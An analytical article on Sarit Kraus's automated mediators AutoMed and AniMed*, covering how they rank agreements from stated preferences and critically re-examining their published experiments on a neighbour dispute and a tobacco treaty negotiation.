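# Sarit Kraus's automated mediator for human negotiations

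## What the mediator must be told about a dispute

An automated mediator is a program that proposes agreements to two people in a dispute but cannot impose them. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has built several with changing groups of colleagues. An early one was AutoMed, a text-based program by Michal Chalamish and Kraus. Raz Lin, Yehoshua Gev and Kraus introduced its successor, AniMed*, in 2011. AniMed* follows a negotiation between two people on a video call, and an animated figure occasionally fills their screens to suggest a compromise.

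Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, argue for automating mediation because human mediators can be expensive and the parties may be unable to agree on one. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, still cite cost, along with the shortage of trained mediators. Lin, Gev and Kraus, in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people might also trust an impartial program more than a human mediator, though they did not measure this.

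An arbitrator can impose a settlement, but the parties can refuse a mediator's suggestion. Researchers distinguish formulating mediators, who suggest solutions, from manipulative mediators, who also press for agreement with threats, penalties or rewards. Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, describe formulation as trying to move a party onto a new position and manipulation as trying to move a party off an old one. AutoMed and AniMed* are both formulating mediators.

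They are also general-purpose, unlike earlier programs. PERSUADER, a manipulative mediator for labour disputes, relied on a store of past cases and was never tested with human negotiators, and Family Winner advised divorcing couples on how to trade assets. AutoMed and AniMed* need no past cases, only a description of the dispute in a fixed form. The dispute that Kraus and her colleagues used in their experiments from 2011 onwards illustrates that form.

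### Alex and Tyler

Elizabeth Salmon and Michele Gelfand, psychologists at the University of Maryland, wrote the case. Alex and Tyler are neighbours in a small apartment building who disagree about five things. Alex leaves trash in the stairwell every morning, and Tyler has noisy guests late at night. Both want the basketball court on Saturdays and the patio in the evenings. Cars keep blocking the parking lot, and each suspects the other's friends.

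Each of these is an issue with a short list of options. For the court, the options range from Alex playing as long as Alex likes, through two hours or one hour, to Alex staying away on Saturdays. A full agreement picks one option for every issue. With five issues and five options each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 possible agreements (Lin, Gev and Kraus, 2011, *Facilitating Better Negotiation Solutions using AniMed*). A partial proposal settles some of the issues and leaves the rest open.

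Participants in an experiment have no personal stake in Alex's trash, so each receives a private score sheet that assigns points to every option. Salmon's master's thesis, *Cultural Contingencies of Mediation* (2012), prints both sheets in full. It words a few options slightly differently from the 2011 version and replaces Tyler with a character called Deniz, but the totals match those that Lin and colleagues report. The table lists the options in Alex's order of preference, with Tyler's points for each option beside them.

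| Issue | Alex's points | Tyler's points for the same options |
|---|---|---|
| Trash | 200, 150, 100, 50, 0 | 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| Basketball court | 80, 60, 40, 20, 0 | 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 |
| Noise | 200, 150, 100, 50, 0 | 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| Patio | 400, 300, 200, 100, 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Parking | 120, 90, 60, 30, 0 | 120, 90, 60, 30, 0 |

The two neighbours want the same thing on parking, although they may not notice while quarrelling. On trash and noise, one gains exactly the points the other loses. A mediator can help most with the court and the patio, because Alex cares more about the patio and Tyler cares more about the court. Suppose they split both evenly, so that Alex gets an hour on the court and Tyler gets an hour a night on the patio. Each then has 240 points from the two issues, 200 from the one they care about more and 40 from the other. If Alex instead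 gives up the court entirely and Tyler gives up the patio, each loses 40 points on one issue and gains 200 on the other. Each ends up with 400 points, 160 more than under the even split, although the even split looks fair.

If they make that trade, split trash and noise, and take the best option on parking, each scores 720. This agreement is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agreement would give one side more points without giving the other fewer. It also has the highest possible joint score, the sum of the two negotiators' points, at 1,440. If Alex instead won outright on trash and noise, the joint score would be the same, but Alex would get 920 points and Tyler 520. The 720 deal is more balanced, but neither the joint score nor Pareto-optimality measures that.

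If the two sides don't reach a full agreement, the status quo applies. Here that is a slow and costly company procedure worth 280 points to each neighbour. Each would also get 280 points if they made the trade the wrong way round, with Alex taking the court and Tyler the patio, split trash and noise, and did nothing about parking. Almost any sensible deal is better than none, so the hard part of this dispute is finding a good one.

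The published accounts differ on which issues are zero-sum and which can be traded. Lin and colleagues describe the court and the patio as the issues on which one side's gain is the other's loss, and trash and noise as the pair to trade. Salmon and colleagues describe the reverse, which matches the table. The evidence in the 2011 papers favours Salmon's version. In their worked example, Lin and colleagues give the patio an importance of 5 for Alex and 1 for Tyler, and the court 1 for Alex and 4 for Tyler, while trash and noise have equal importance for both. They also report in the workshop paper that quiet after 1 a.m., the middle option on noise, gave the two sides equal points, which would not happen if one of them cared far more about noise than the other. Lin and colleagues' description of the issues is therefore probably a mistake. Their worked example does not fully match the score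 sheets either, since it ranks parking near the top for both neighbours, although parking is worth less to them than trash or noise.

### Why rankings and not points

Each negotiator gives the mediator a preference ranking, which orders the issues by importance and the options within each issue. The ranking contains no exact values, and the mediator never receives the score sheets. Alex's ranking shows that the patio matters more than the court, but not that it matters five times as much.

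A ranking gives the mediator less information than exact values would, and Chalamish and Kraus accept that loss deliberately. Most negotiation software of the time worked with exact values, which people find hard to supply. Asking for them is close to absurd in some disputes, because the options involve imprisonment, serious injury or deaths. To rank options, a person only has to say which of two they would rather have.

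A ranking of preferences doesn't always show which of two whole agreements a person prefers. Chalamish and Kraus give the example of a job applicant who ranks salary first, then the pension and promotion prospects together, then a company car, then working hours. One offer has a middling salary, the better pension and a seven-hour day. Another has the top salary, the ordinary pension and a nine-hour day, with everything else the same. The ranking doesn't determine which offer the applicant prefers, so to choose between them the program has to convert ranks into rough scores by assuming that the steps between options are even. The resulting order is an estimate that can be wrong.

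Chalamish and Kraus tested whether rankings are at least easier to give than numbers. They recruited 24 pairs of science students at Bar-Ilan to play an applicant and an employer at a software company. Each pair first agreed on a list of issues and options for the contract. Then one student ranked their own preferences, while the other divided 100 points among the issues and scored the options on any scale they chose. The applicant did the ranking in half the pairs and the employer in the other half, so that the role could not explain the result.

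Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 6 seconds for working with numbers. The person working with numbers finished first in only four of the 24 pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rankers rated the ease of the task at 8.88, while those working with numbers rated it at 7.46. The rankers also rated their accuracy slightly higher, at 8.54 compared with 8.04, but Chalamish and Kraus report a statistically significant difference in accuracy only for the ratings participants gave to the separate screens, which averaged 8.49 and 7.88.

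The saving in time and effort is convincing. The finding on accuracy needs more care because it concerns how accurate people felt they had been. A ranking contains less information than a set of numbers, so people have less to feel unsure about. No mediation followed the exercise, so the experiment did not test whether a mediator finds better agreements from rankings than from points, which is the comparison a designer would most want.

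Some later systems do not use rankings. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) went back to asking people to divide 100 points among the issues, this time in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, and asked them again after it ended. The average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.58. The order of people's priorities had therefore changed, so a ranking taken at the start would also have become partly outdated. Bergen and Kraus's mediator, which is built on a language model, replaces the form with a conversation from which it infers one party's priorities.

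### AutoMed and the tobacco treaty

AutoMed's own trial used a different dispute, over an international treaty on tobacco. Chalamish and Kraus had 82 students negotiate in pairs, one for Great Britain and the other for Zimbabwe. The five issues were the size of a fund to help countries give up tobacco growing, whether donors could cut other aid to pay for it, the trade policy of each country, and a forum on other health problems. These allowed 432 possible agreements. The students exchanged offers by choosing options from lists on a screen, for up to 14 periods of two minutes. Each period without a deal earned Britain 5 million dollars and cost Zimbabwe 6 million. AutoMed monitored 21 of the pairs and sent them proposals, while the other 20 negotiated alone.

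| | With AutoMed | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 20 |
| Reached full agreement | 21 | 15 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 3 |
| One side walked out | 0 | 2 |
| Average length, in periods | 5.9 | 8.55 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.63 |

The differences in agreement and in speed are both statistically significant. The mediated pairs finished in about 12 minutes and the others in about 17. Zimbabwe walked out of both talks that broke off.

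It is less clear how AutoMed brought this about. Only seven of the 21 mediated pairs settled by accepting one of its proposals. The other 14 pairs worked out their own terms, though ten people in them said the program had helped them find the solution. In total, 24 of the 42 participants either accepted a proposal or said the program had helped. The proposals may also have prompted the rest by showing them combinations they had not considered.

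Almost all of the gain in satisfaction went to students playing Britain, who averaged 7.9 with AutoMed and 6.65 without, a significant difference. Students playing Zimbabwe averaged 6.71 and 6.625, which is no real difference. Chalamish and Kraus attribute this to Britain's stronger position, since it had less to lose. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a neutral mediator may not help both sides equally. People with a mediator settled more often and sooner, but the results don't include what the agreements were worth to each side, so the quicker settlements may have been poor ones.

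Two features of the trial limit how widely its results apply. First, Chalamish and Kraus supplied the preferences. Every student playing Britain had the same ranking, every student playing Zimbabwe had another, and AutoMed received both in advance. The mediator's information was therefore certain to be correct, which no real party could guarantee. Second, both countries ranked the issues in the same order of importance, with the fund first and aid second. A trade like Alex's court for Tyler's patio depends on the two sides caring about different things, so AutoMed had no chance to find one in the treaty negotiation. Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge this and assume that the program would cope.

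A ranked list of issues cannot show that two options are worse together than separately, as the compromise that AutoMed computed for the treaty illustrates. It combined a fund of 10 billion dollars, no cuts to other aid and a committee to plan future health talks with higher tariffs in Zimbabwe and lower imports into Britain. Each country got the trade policy it ranked first for itself. But according to the students' briefing, either measure could lead to a trade war, and the compromise contained both. By the program's scoring, leaving trade as it was would have suited the two sides equally well.

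Chalamish and Kraus named two further weaknesses in AutoMed. First, it proposed only full agreements, even though the negotiators themselves could make partial proposals. People find it easier to settle one or two issues at a time, and a full proposal reopens all five, which is difficult for parties who have just made progress on one, such as the trash. Second, AutoMed's proposals appeared as text. This worked well enough when the whole negotiation took place in text, but on a video call the parties look at each other and can easily miss a written message at the edge of the screen. Chalamish and Kraus suggested bolder text, an animated figure or a voice. Lin, Gev and Kraus addressed both weaknesses in AniMed*, which had an animated figure and a voice and could make partial proposals.

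## Choosing a compromise and presenting it

AniMed* must find one proposal among the 3,125 possible agreements between Alex and Tyler, using only each side's rankings of the issues and the options. Lin and colleagues describe a five-step procedure. Before the talks begin, the program ranks all the agreements for each side. During the talks, it discards agreements that don't fit the latest proposals, removes those that are not Pareto-optimal, sorts the rest, and then looks for a partial proposal. Much of this procedure comes from AutoMed.

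### From a ranking to an order of agreements

The program first gives every agreement a score for each negotiator. Suppose an issue has b options, listed from worst to best. The option in place i then gets the value

(i − 1) / (b − 1)

so the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. With five options, the values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The program multiplies each value by the importance of the issue, which is 1 for the least important issue and rises to 5 in a dispute with five issues, and adds up the results. In Lin and colleagues' worked example, the patio has an importance of 5 for Alex. Alex's favourite patio option therefore adds 5 to an agreement's score, and the middle option adds 2.5.

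AutoMed uses the same formula, and Chalamish and Kraus illustrate it with their job applicant, for whom salary has an importance of 5, the pension and promotion 3 each, the car 2 and working hours 1. The offer with the middling salary and the better pension scores 9.17. They give the offer with the top salary and the ordinary pension a score of 8, but they count the ordinary pension as 0. It is the middle option of three and should add 1.5, which raises the second offer's score to 9.5, above the first. The error affects only the illustration, but it shows that a small difference in score can change which offer the program treats as better.

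Next, the program ranks all the agreements by score, separately for each negotiator, from 1 for the worst to the total number of agreements for the best. The mediator uses these ranks in place of the points it doesn't have.

The ranks are less precise than they look because many agreements have the same score. With the importances in the worked example, each neighbour's scores run from 0 to 15 in steps of 0.25, so the 3,125 agreements share only 61 possible scores, an average of about 51 agreements per score. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chalamish and Kraus explain how their programs order agreements with equal scores, so two agreements a few dozen places apart may have the same score.

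### An example with seven solutions

Lin and colleagues illustrate the next three steps with an imaginary dispute with only seven possible solutions. Negotiator A has just proposed solution 3, and negotiator B solution 5.

| Solution | A's rank | B's rank | Joint rank | Difference | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | Goes: A ranks it below A's own proposal |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | Goes: A ranks it below A's own proposal |
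| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | Stays |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Stays |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | Goes: solution 6 is better for both |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | Stays, and comes first |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Goes: B ranks it below B's own proposal |

The filter removes every solution that either negotiator ranks below their own last proposal, which eliminates solutions 1, 2 and 7. The program then removes solution 5, which is not Pareto-optimal because both negotiators rank solution 6 higher. Solutions 3, 4 and 6 remain.

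The program sorts the remaining solutions by joint rank, the sum of the two negotiators' ranks, with the highest first. It breaks ties by putting the solution that shares more options with the negotiators' recent proposals first. If the solutions are still tied, the one with the smaller difference between its two ranks comes first. Solution 6 comes out on top with a joint rank of 9, although it is near the top of A's list and in the lower half of B's. Solution 4 has two equal ranks, but its joint rank is only 8, so the program places it below Solution 6 without reaching the tie-breakers.

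AutoMed also puts the joint rank first, and Chalamish and Kraus call the result the fairest agreement. In one of their examples, which has eight agreements, the program picks an agreement with ranks of 7 and 4 over one with ranks of 4 and 5. The method still excludes the most lopsided outcome, an agreement that is best for one side and worst for the other. Its joint rank is one more than the number of agreements, which is always the average over a full list. So either another agreement has a higher joint rank, or all the joint ranks are equal and the program picks the most even agreement.

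Lin and colleagues added similarity to recent proposals as a criterion in AniMed* so that negotiators would see the mediator's suggestions as relevant to what they were discussing. For the same reason, AniMed* never repeats a proposal identical to either side's last one. But it considers similarity before evenness, so it can favour a lopsided agreement because it resembles recent proposals. If Alex and Tyler have been discussing deals in which Alex wins on both trash and noise, AniMed* will choose a deal of that kind over a more balanced one with the same joint rank.

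### A problem with the filter

The seven-solution example is unusual because each side prefers the other's proposal to its own. A, for instance, gives rank 5 to B's proposal and only rank 3 to its own. So either side could simply accept the other's proposal.

Negotiators normally ask for more than the other side is offering. Lin and colleagues do not work through such a case. Suppose there are seven agreements and the two sides rank them in exactly opposite order, giving pairs of ranks from (1,7) and (2,6) to (7,1), with A's rank first. A demands (6,2) and B demands (2,6). The filter as printed removes every agreement that either side ranks below 6. No agreement is left, so the mediator has nothing to propose.

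AutoMed's filter keeps the agreements that A prefers to B's offer and that B prefers to A's offer. Here both sides must do better than rank 2, which leaves (3,5), (4,4) and (5,3). All three have a joint rank of 8, so the tie-break picks (4,4).

The neighbours' score sheets show the same difference. Suppose Alex and Tyler both accept the trade of the court for the patio and the best option on parking, but each demands to win on trash and noise. Each then asks for 920 points and offers the other 520. A filter that protects both demands would need an agreement worth 920 to each, or 1,840 in total, but the highest possible joint score is 1,440. AutoMed's rule requires only that each get more than 520, so the balanced deal, worth 720 to each, qualifies. The program uses estimated ranks rather than points, but the logic is the same.

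The printed filter can still work when both demands waste points. Suppose each neighbour demands to win on trash and noise, to split the court and the patio evenly, and to do nothing about parking. Each is then asking for only 640 points, so the 720 deal gives both more than they asked for.

The printed rule may misdescribe what AniMed* did. Lin and colleagues write that AutoMed's strategy motivated this step, yet their rule differs from AutoMed's. Their workshop paper also has a discrepancy. It uses other numbers for the seven solutions and a more realistic disagreement, with A demanding (5,3) and B demanding (3,6). The rule in the text leaves four solutions, but the pseudo-code printed with it would leave none. Salmon and colleagues, who used a related program in 2013, describe a different rule. Their mediator discarded agreements with a lower joint rank than the players' last offer. It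 usually proposed only what it estimated would improve the outcome for both sides, but if they were very far apart, it also considered proposals that would help only one.

AutoMed may be the source of the confusion. It presents the agreement it has chosen if that agreement gives both sides more than their own proposals did, or gives at least one side considerably more. The printed filter in AniMed* resembles the first of these conditions, but AniMed* applies it earlier, when selecting which agreements to consider. Anyone rebuilding AniMed* from the published description would have to resolve this confusion first, because the filter as printed would leave the mediator with no full agreement to suggest in many ordinary disagreements.

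Incomplete proposals complicate the comparison further because AutoMed fills in any missing issues with the options that the proposing negotiator likes best. Someone who makes a modest suggestion about the patio therefore appears to demand their favorite option on every other issue as well. Chalamish and Kraus limited this effect in the 2007 version of AutoMed. If the same suggestion came up three times in a row and the negotiators had already settled the missing issues, the program used the settled options instead.

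AutoMed also checks that both sides prefer its suggestion to the status quo, since an agreement with a high joint rank could still be worse for one side than no deal. The pseudo-code for AniMed* has no such check. AniMed* could not have made this check from the rankings in the neighbour dispute, because the formula can only score combinations of the listed options, and the company procedure isn't one. The omission probably did little harm there, because the company procedure was such a poor alternative to a deal.

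### Proposing part of an agreement

In preliminary experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that people mostly negotiated over partial proposals. So after AniMed* finds the best full agreement, it has two ways of finding a smaller suggestion.

The mediator can look for an issue on which both sides want the same thing. In one negotiation, the neighbours had settled the trash, the court, the patio and the noise, and only parking was unresolved. AniMed* proposed calling the police about the blocked cars, which was the best option for both.

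The other way is to look for a trade. For this, the program compares how important each issue is to the two sides.

| Issue | Importance for Alex | Importance for Tyler | Tyler's minus Alex's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Basketball court | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Parking | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Noise | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Trash | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For any pair of issues, the program subtracts one difference from the other. The court and the patio give 3 − (−4) = 7, the highest of any pair, so they are the best candidates for a trade. In the workshop paper, Lin and colleagues explain that people tend to think of issues as either important or unimportant. The measure is meant to find a pair in which one issue is important only to Alex and the other only to Tyler.

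The scoring formula shows why such a trade helps. Suppose the neighbours want opposite things on both issues. If Alex gets the patio and Tyler gets the court, the two issues add 5 to Alex's score and 4 to Tyler's. If they settle on the middle option for both, Alex gets 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and Tyler gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Both score higher by trading, and the mediator can work this out without seeing a score sheet.

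The measure doesn't reflect whether the two sides disagree on an issue. The same calculation makes the patio and parking the second-best pair, with a result of 5, even though the neighbours want the same thing on parking and so have nothing to give up there. The program has to identify parking as a shared interest first, or it could suggest a concession that helps nobody.

AutoMed can also improve a deal after the negotiators have reached it. The program checks whether a full agreement is Pareto-optimal. If it is not, AutoMed goes down its joint list from the top until it finds a Pareto-optimal agreement that is better for both people, and proposes that. If either person refuses, the original agreement stands, so the proposal is relatively safe for both. Suppose Alex and Tyler split everything evenly except parking, on which they choose the best option. Each has 560 points, and trading the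 court for the patio would raise both to 720. Salmon and colleagues' mediator had this feature too, but Lin and colleagues do not describe it for AniMed*.

### When and how the mediator speaks

AniMed* can't follow a conversation. Alex and Tyler talk freely over the video link, but they have to make, accept and reject formal proposals through an on-screen form. If they settle the trash issue aloud and enter nothing, the mediator has no record of the agreement. It makes its first suggestion only after both sides have proposed or accepted something.

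Chalamish and Kraus found no guidance in the literature on when a mediator should step in, so they developed AutoMed's rules by trial and error. AutoMed waits until both sides have made a proposal. It makes no suggestion if they reached a partial agreement in the last round, to avoid disturbing a productive discussion, or if it would be repeating its suggestion from that round. Salmon and colleagues' program checked whether to make a suggestion whenever a participant made or accepted a proposal. It did not repeat anything from its last two messages or anything the participants had proposed in the previous 90 seconds. In the trial Salmon reports in her thesis, mediated pairs received about six proposals on average, but some received none and others as many as 14.

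Each suggestion from AniMed* includes a ready-made reason, which is that the neighbours can achieve higher scores if they make the trade. The wording changes slightly if they have already discussed or settled the issues involved. A sample message from Salmon and colleagues' program states that "you could achieve a high score on the patio issue" by compromising on the court. This simple argument appeals to the reader's own score and gives no reason why the other side deserves the concession.

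An animated figure delivers the message in English through commercial text-to-speech software, with a written translation into the participants' native language. The figure fills the screen so that nobody can hide or ignore it. At the start, it introduces itself to try to win both sides' trust. Lin and colleagues hoped that the figure would seem less cold than a block of text, and they cite research by Nass and Moon on people's social responses to computers as one reason for the design. But every suggestion interrupts the conversation and hides the other person's face, so a badly timed one is more disruptive than a line of text would be. Lin and colleagues do not describe a rule like AutoMed's for staying silent while the parties are making progress.

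Salmon's team chose a less intrusive design. They piloted plain text messages, text with a written introduction and an avatar, and an animated figure that also spoke. Pilot participants reported that text with an introduction and an avatar gave the mediator the most presence and raised the least suspicion. Suspicion mattered in that study because the team told participants that the mediator was a trained human. Participants in the 2011 experiments didn't know whether their mediator was a person or a program.

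The full version of AniMed* complements the mediator's suggestions with a calculator that shows negotiators how many points any solution would give them. Alex may feel that giving up the court is a defeat, but the calculator shows that the trade is worth 160 points more than splitting both issues. People in a real dispute have no score sheet, however, and would first have to put numbers on their own preferences, a task Chalamish and Kraus wanted to spare them.

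### Uneven steps and stubborn negotiators

The scoring formula assumes that options are separated by equal steps in value, which is doubtful even in AutoMed's own trial. Zimbabwe's options for the tobacco fund, from worst to best, were no fund, 10 billion dollars, 50 billion and 100 billion. The formula treats the first 10 billion as worth as much as the next 40 billion. That might be right for a country desperate for any fund, but the program cannot check whether it is.

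This weakness could not show up in the neighbour dispute, because the options within every issue are evenly spaced on both score sheets. The formula also treats every step in an issue's importance as adding the same amount. This happens to give the right ratio between Alex's patio and court, which have importances of 5 and 1 and maximum values of 400 and 80 points. If the patio had been worth only slightly more than the court, Alex could have given the same ranking, and the mediator would have overestimated what Alex gained from the trade.

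The other weakness, which Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge, is that AutoMed ignores how far each side has already moved. If one negotiator makes concessions and the other does not, a search for the middle ground "will inevitably favor the second negotiator". They had already identified the problem in 2007 and planned to fix it.

The seven opposed agreements show how large the effect can be. When A demands (6,2) and B demands (2,6), AutoMed proposes (4,4). If B then concedes and offers (4,4) while A doesn't move, the program looks for an agreement that A prefers to (4,4) and B prefers to (6,2). Only (5,3) qualifies, so the mediator responds to B's offer of an even split by proposing that A get more than half. A negotiator who understood the rule would have good reason to open with an extreme demand and keep to it.

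AniMed*'s filter, as printed, has the same bias in another form. Each side's last demand sets the minimum the mediator will propose for that side, so a negotiator who asks for less lowers their own minimum, while a stubborn one keeps theirs.

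## Testing whether the mediator improves the deal

Lin and colleagues tested AniMed* with 130 undergraduate and graduate students in computer science. The students formed 65 pairs, with one student playing Alex and the other Tyler. Thirteen pairs negotiated under each of five conditions, and no student took part in more than one condition.

Before the negotiation, the students heard instructions, watched a video about the procedure and the dispute, and received a handout with their own score sheet. Their task was to get the best deal they could for themselves. Each pair then had 28 minutes to talk by video and enter formal proposals in the system. Either student could walk out at any point, which had the same result as running out of time.

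One group negotiated without a mediator, and another had AutoMed, which sends full agreements as text. The other three groups had versions of the new program. AniMed* had the animated figure and the points calculator, AniMed had the figure but no calculator, and AniMed− displayed its proposals as plain text without the figure. Afterwards the students rated their satisfaction with the outcome from 0 to 4 and the mediator's helpfulness, apparently on the same scale.

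| | Alex's points | Tyler's points | Joint score | Standard deviation of joint score | Satisfaction | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AniMed* | 735 | 669 | 1,404 | 59 | 3.31 | 2.00 |
| AniMed | 723 | 665 | 1,388 | 75 | 3.29 | 1.08 |
| AniMed− | 674 | 609 | 1,283 | 164 | 3.23 | 0.96 |
| AutoMed | 651 | 590 | 1,241 | 145 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| No mediator | 645 | 595 | 1,240 | 150 | 3.19 | – |

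Both sides scored higher with AniMed* than without a mediator, Alex by an average of 90 points and Tyler by 74. AutoMed made no difference to the joint score.

Lin and colleagues swap the first two joint scores in the text of their journal article, giving 1,388 for AniMed* and 1,404 for AniMed. Their table must be right, because Alex's and Tyler's average scores with AniMed* add up to 1,404.

### How close the pairs came to the best deal

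Two neighbours have a joint score of 560 without a deal and 1,440 with the best deal, so a pair can gain at most 880 points by agreeing. Pairs with AniMed* gained 844 points on average, or 96% of the maximum gain. The share was 94% with AniMed, 82% with AniMed−, and 77% both with AutoMed and without a mediator. These percentages are based on a highest possible joint score of 1,440, the total from Salmon's score sheets.

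The unmediated pairs did fairly well by this measure. Taking the best option on parking and splitting everything else evenly gives a joint score of 1,120, or 64% of the possible gain. The average unmediated pair scored higher, so many of these students must have found at least part of the trade between the court and the patio.

According to the score sheets, each step away from the best trade on the court or the patio lowers a pair's joint score by 80 points, and each step away from the best parking option lowers it by 60. The unmediated pairs fell short of the maximum by 200 points on average, or two and a half steps on the court or the patio, while pairs with AniMed* fell short by only 36. Since a pair that misses the maximum loses at least 60 points, at least six of the 13 AniMed* pairs must have reached it.

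Lin and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs reached agreement, but the standard deviations show that all of them did. The mediated pairs' higher averages therefore don't come from fewer failed negotiations, although mediated pairs did reach agreement more often in AutoMed's earlier trial. A pair without a deal would have scored 680 points below the unmediated average. In a group of 13, one such pair would raise the standard deviation to at least 196, even if the other 12 pairs had identical scores, but the actual figure was 150. The same check rules out a failed negotiation in the other four groups.

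So no pair ended entirely at the status quo, and the gain came from better deals. A few pairs may still have run out of time with some issues settled, since accepted partial proposals took effect under the workshop paper's rules. AniMed* also made the results more uniform, partly because so many pairs were at or near the maximum.

### How firm the differences are

Lin and colleagues compared the groups with Scheffé's test, which guards against chance findings across many comparisons. They report that AniMed* and AniMed produced significantly higher joint scores than each of the other three conditions. The p-values, which measure how likely such a difference would be if the conditions had no effect, range from below 0.004 to below 0.02. They found no significant difference between AniMed* and AniMed.

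These p-values don't fit the averages and standard deviations in the same article. With 13 pairs in each of five groups and this much variation, a difference must be about 157 points to be significant at the usual 5% level under Scheffé's test. AniMed* is ahead of AutoMed by 163 points and of the group with no mediator by 164, so both differences are narrowly significant. AniMed's leads over the same two groups, 147 and 148 points, fall just short. AniMed* and AniMed lead AniMed− by 121 and 105 points, which is well short. The separate gains for Alex and Tyler with AniMed* are also well short of the nearly 120 points that each would need.

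An ordinary t-test is less strict because it doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons. All of these joint-score differences would be statistically significant under it, though the 105-point one only barely. Lin and colleagues used t-tests in the workshop paper, and their p-values match one-sided tests, which test only whether the mediated pairs did better and so halve the p-value. For AniMed compared with no mediator, they report 0.045 for Alex's gain and 0.041 for Tyler's. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the joint score would still be only about 0.004.

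The main result, that pairs with the full mediator reached better deals than pairs without one, is therefore reasonably secure. The evidence about which part of the mediator produced the improvement is weaker.

### What the animated figure contributed

Removing the animated figure lowered a pair's score by either 105 or 121 points. Lin and colleagues describe AniMed− as the version without the figure, but they don't make clear whether it kept the calculator. If it did, it should be compared with AniMed*, and the drop is 121 points. If it didn't, it should be compared with AniMed, and the drop is 105.

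The helpfulness ratings suggest that AniMed− had no calculator. Students rated the mediator 2.00 when they had the calculator and the figure, but only 1.08 when they had the figure alone. AniMed− received 0.96, which would be surprisingly low if it had included the calculator, the feature students seem to have valued most.

AniMed− used the new method of choosing proposals, including partial ones, and presented them as text. It was 43 points ahead of no mediator and 42 ahead of AutoMed, and Lin and colleagues report neither difference as significant. The method may have helped a little without the figure, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

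The figure's effect may have come from persuasion, if the students took suggestions more seriously when they came from a speaking face. Or the figure may only have made them notice good proposals because it filled the screen.

AutoMed's results seem to favour the second explanation, but the two trials measured different things. In the tobacco negotiation, its text messages helped pairs reach more agreements and reach them faster. In the neighbour dispute, held on a video call, where Chalamish and Kraus had expected text to attract too little attention, the messages made no difference to the joint score. Every pair in that trial reached a deal, and Lin and colleagues don't report how long the negotiations took, so neither of the earlier benefits could have shown up in their results.

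Anyone designing a mediator needs to know which explanation is right. If people only needed to notice the proposals, a full-screen text message might work as well as an animated figure. If the figure persuaded them, it could also persuade people to accept a poor proposal, such as one the program chose using inaccurate rankings. Showing one group full-screen text and another a small talking figure in the corner of the screen would help separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues did not run this test or report how many of the mediator's proposals the students accepted.

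Lin and colleagues counted the proposals that the negotiators made to each other. The average was 7.38 with AniMed, 6.46 with AniMed*, 5.77 with AutoMed and 6.38 without a mediator. They suggest that the mediator made people aware of solutions that they later proposed themselves. But the differences are not significant, and pairs with AniMed*, who had the best results, exchanged about as many proposals as the unmediated pairs, so if the mediator gave people ideas, it improved their proposals without increasing the number.

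The timing of the experiment is another reason for caution about the figure. The May 2011 workshop paper covers 104 people in four conditions, and its averages and standard deviations are identical to those in Lin and colleagues' journal article, published that November. The workshop paper lacks the AniMed− condition, so Lin and colleagues probably added that group later. The comparison that isolates the figure may therefore be between students from different periods, and they don't describe random assignment in either paper. If the later students were less skilled or less interested, the figure would look more effective than it was.

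The calculator's effect on the deals is even less clear. Pairs who had it scored 16 points more, but pairs with AniMed were already within 52 points of the maximum. A calculator might matter more in a harder dispute, where AniMed alone left more room for improvement.

### Satisfaction and the gap between the neighbours

Students with AniMed* rated their satisfaction at 3.31 out of 4, and students without a mediator rated theirs at 3.19. The difference is not significant, even though pairs with AniMed* scored an average of 164 more points. This surprised Lin and colleagues, but no student saw the other side's score sheet. A student who played Alex without a mediator and scored 645 points had more than twice the value of the status quo and could not know that both sides could have scored 720. The ratings were also high in every group, which left little room for improvement.

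Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a mediator has found a good deal, and that applies to AutoMed's earlier trial as well.

The helpfulness ratings were no better a guide to whether the mediator improved the deal. Students found AniMed* significantly more helpful than AutoMed. But if AniMed− had no calculator, then adding the calculator nearly doubled the rating and raised the joint score by 16 points, while adding the animated figure raised the score by more than 100 points and barely changed the rating. Students may have based their ratings on the calculator, which they used deliberately, and overlooked the suggestions that shaped the deal.

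Alex also did better than Tyler in all five groups, although the score sheets give neither role an advantage. The gap was 66 points with AniMed* and 50 without a mediator. In the workshop paper, Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven deals on noise and trash, which they noticed in the results and the video recordings. On noise, for example, quiet after 1 a.m. gave both sides 100 points, but many pairs settled on quiet after midnight, which gave Alex 150 and Tyler 50. Lin and colleagues think midnight seemed reasonable in the country where the students lived.

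This explanation is plausible and fits the numbers. A pair that chose midnight and split everything else evenly would end 100 points apart, so this choice could account for the whole difference if about half of the unmediated pairs and two-thirds of the AniMed* pairs chose midnight. In Salmon's later version of the case, midnight is the middle option and gives both sides 100 points.

The joint score can't reflect this unfairness, and AniMed* was unlikely to correct it because it puts similarity to recent proposals before evenness. If a pair had been discussing midnight, the mediator was unlikely to suggest 1 a.m.

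The midnight deals also show that the students did not always follow their score sheets. Some who played Tyler accepted an option that lowered their score because it matched their own idea of a reasonable hour. So the ranking the mediator relied on did not fully capture what people wanted, even though the experiment assigned their preferences.

### What the students had no reason to do

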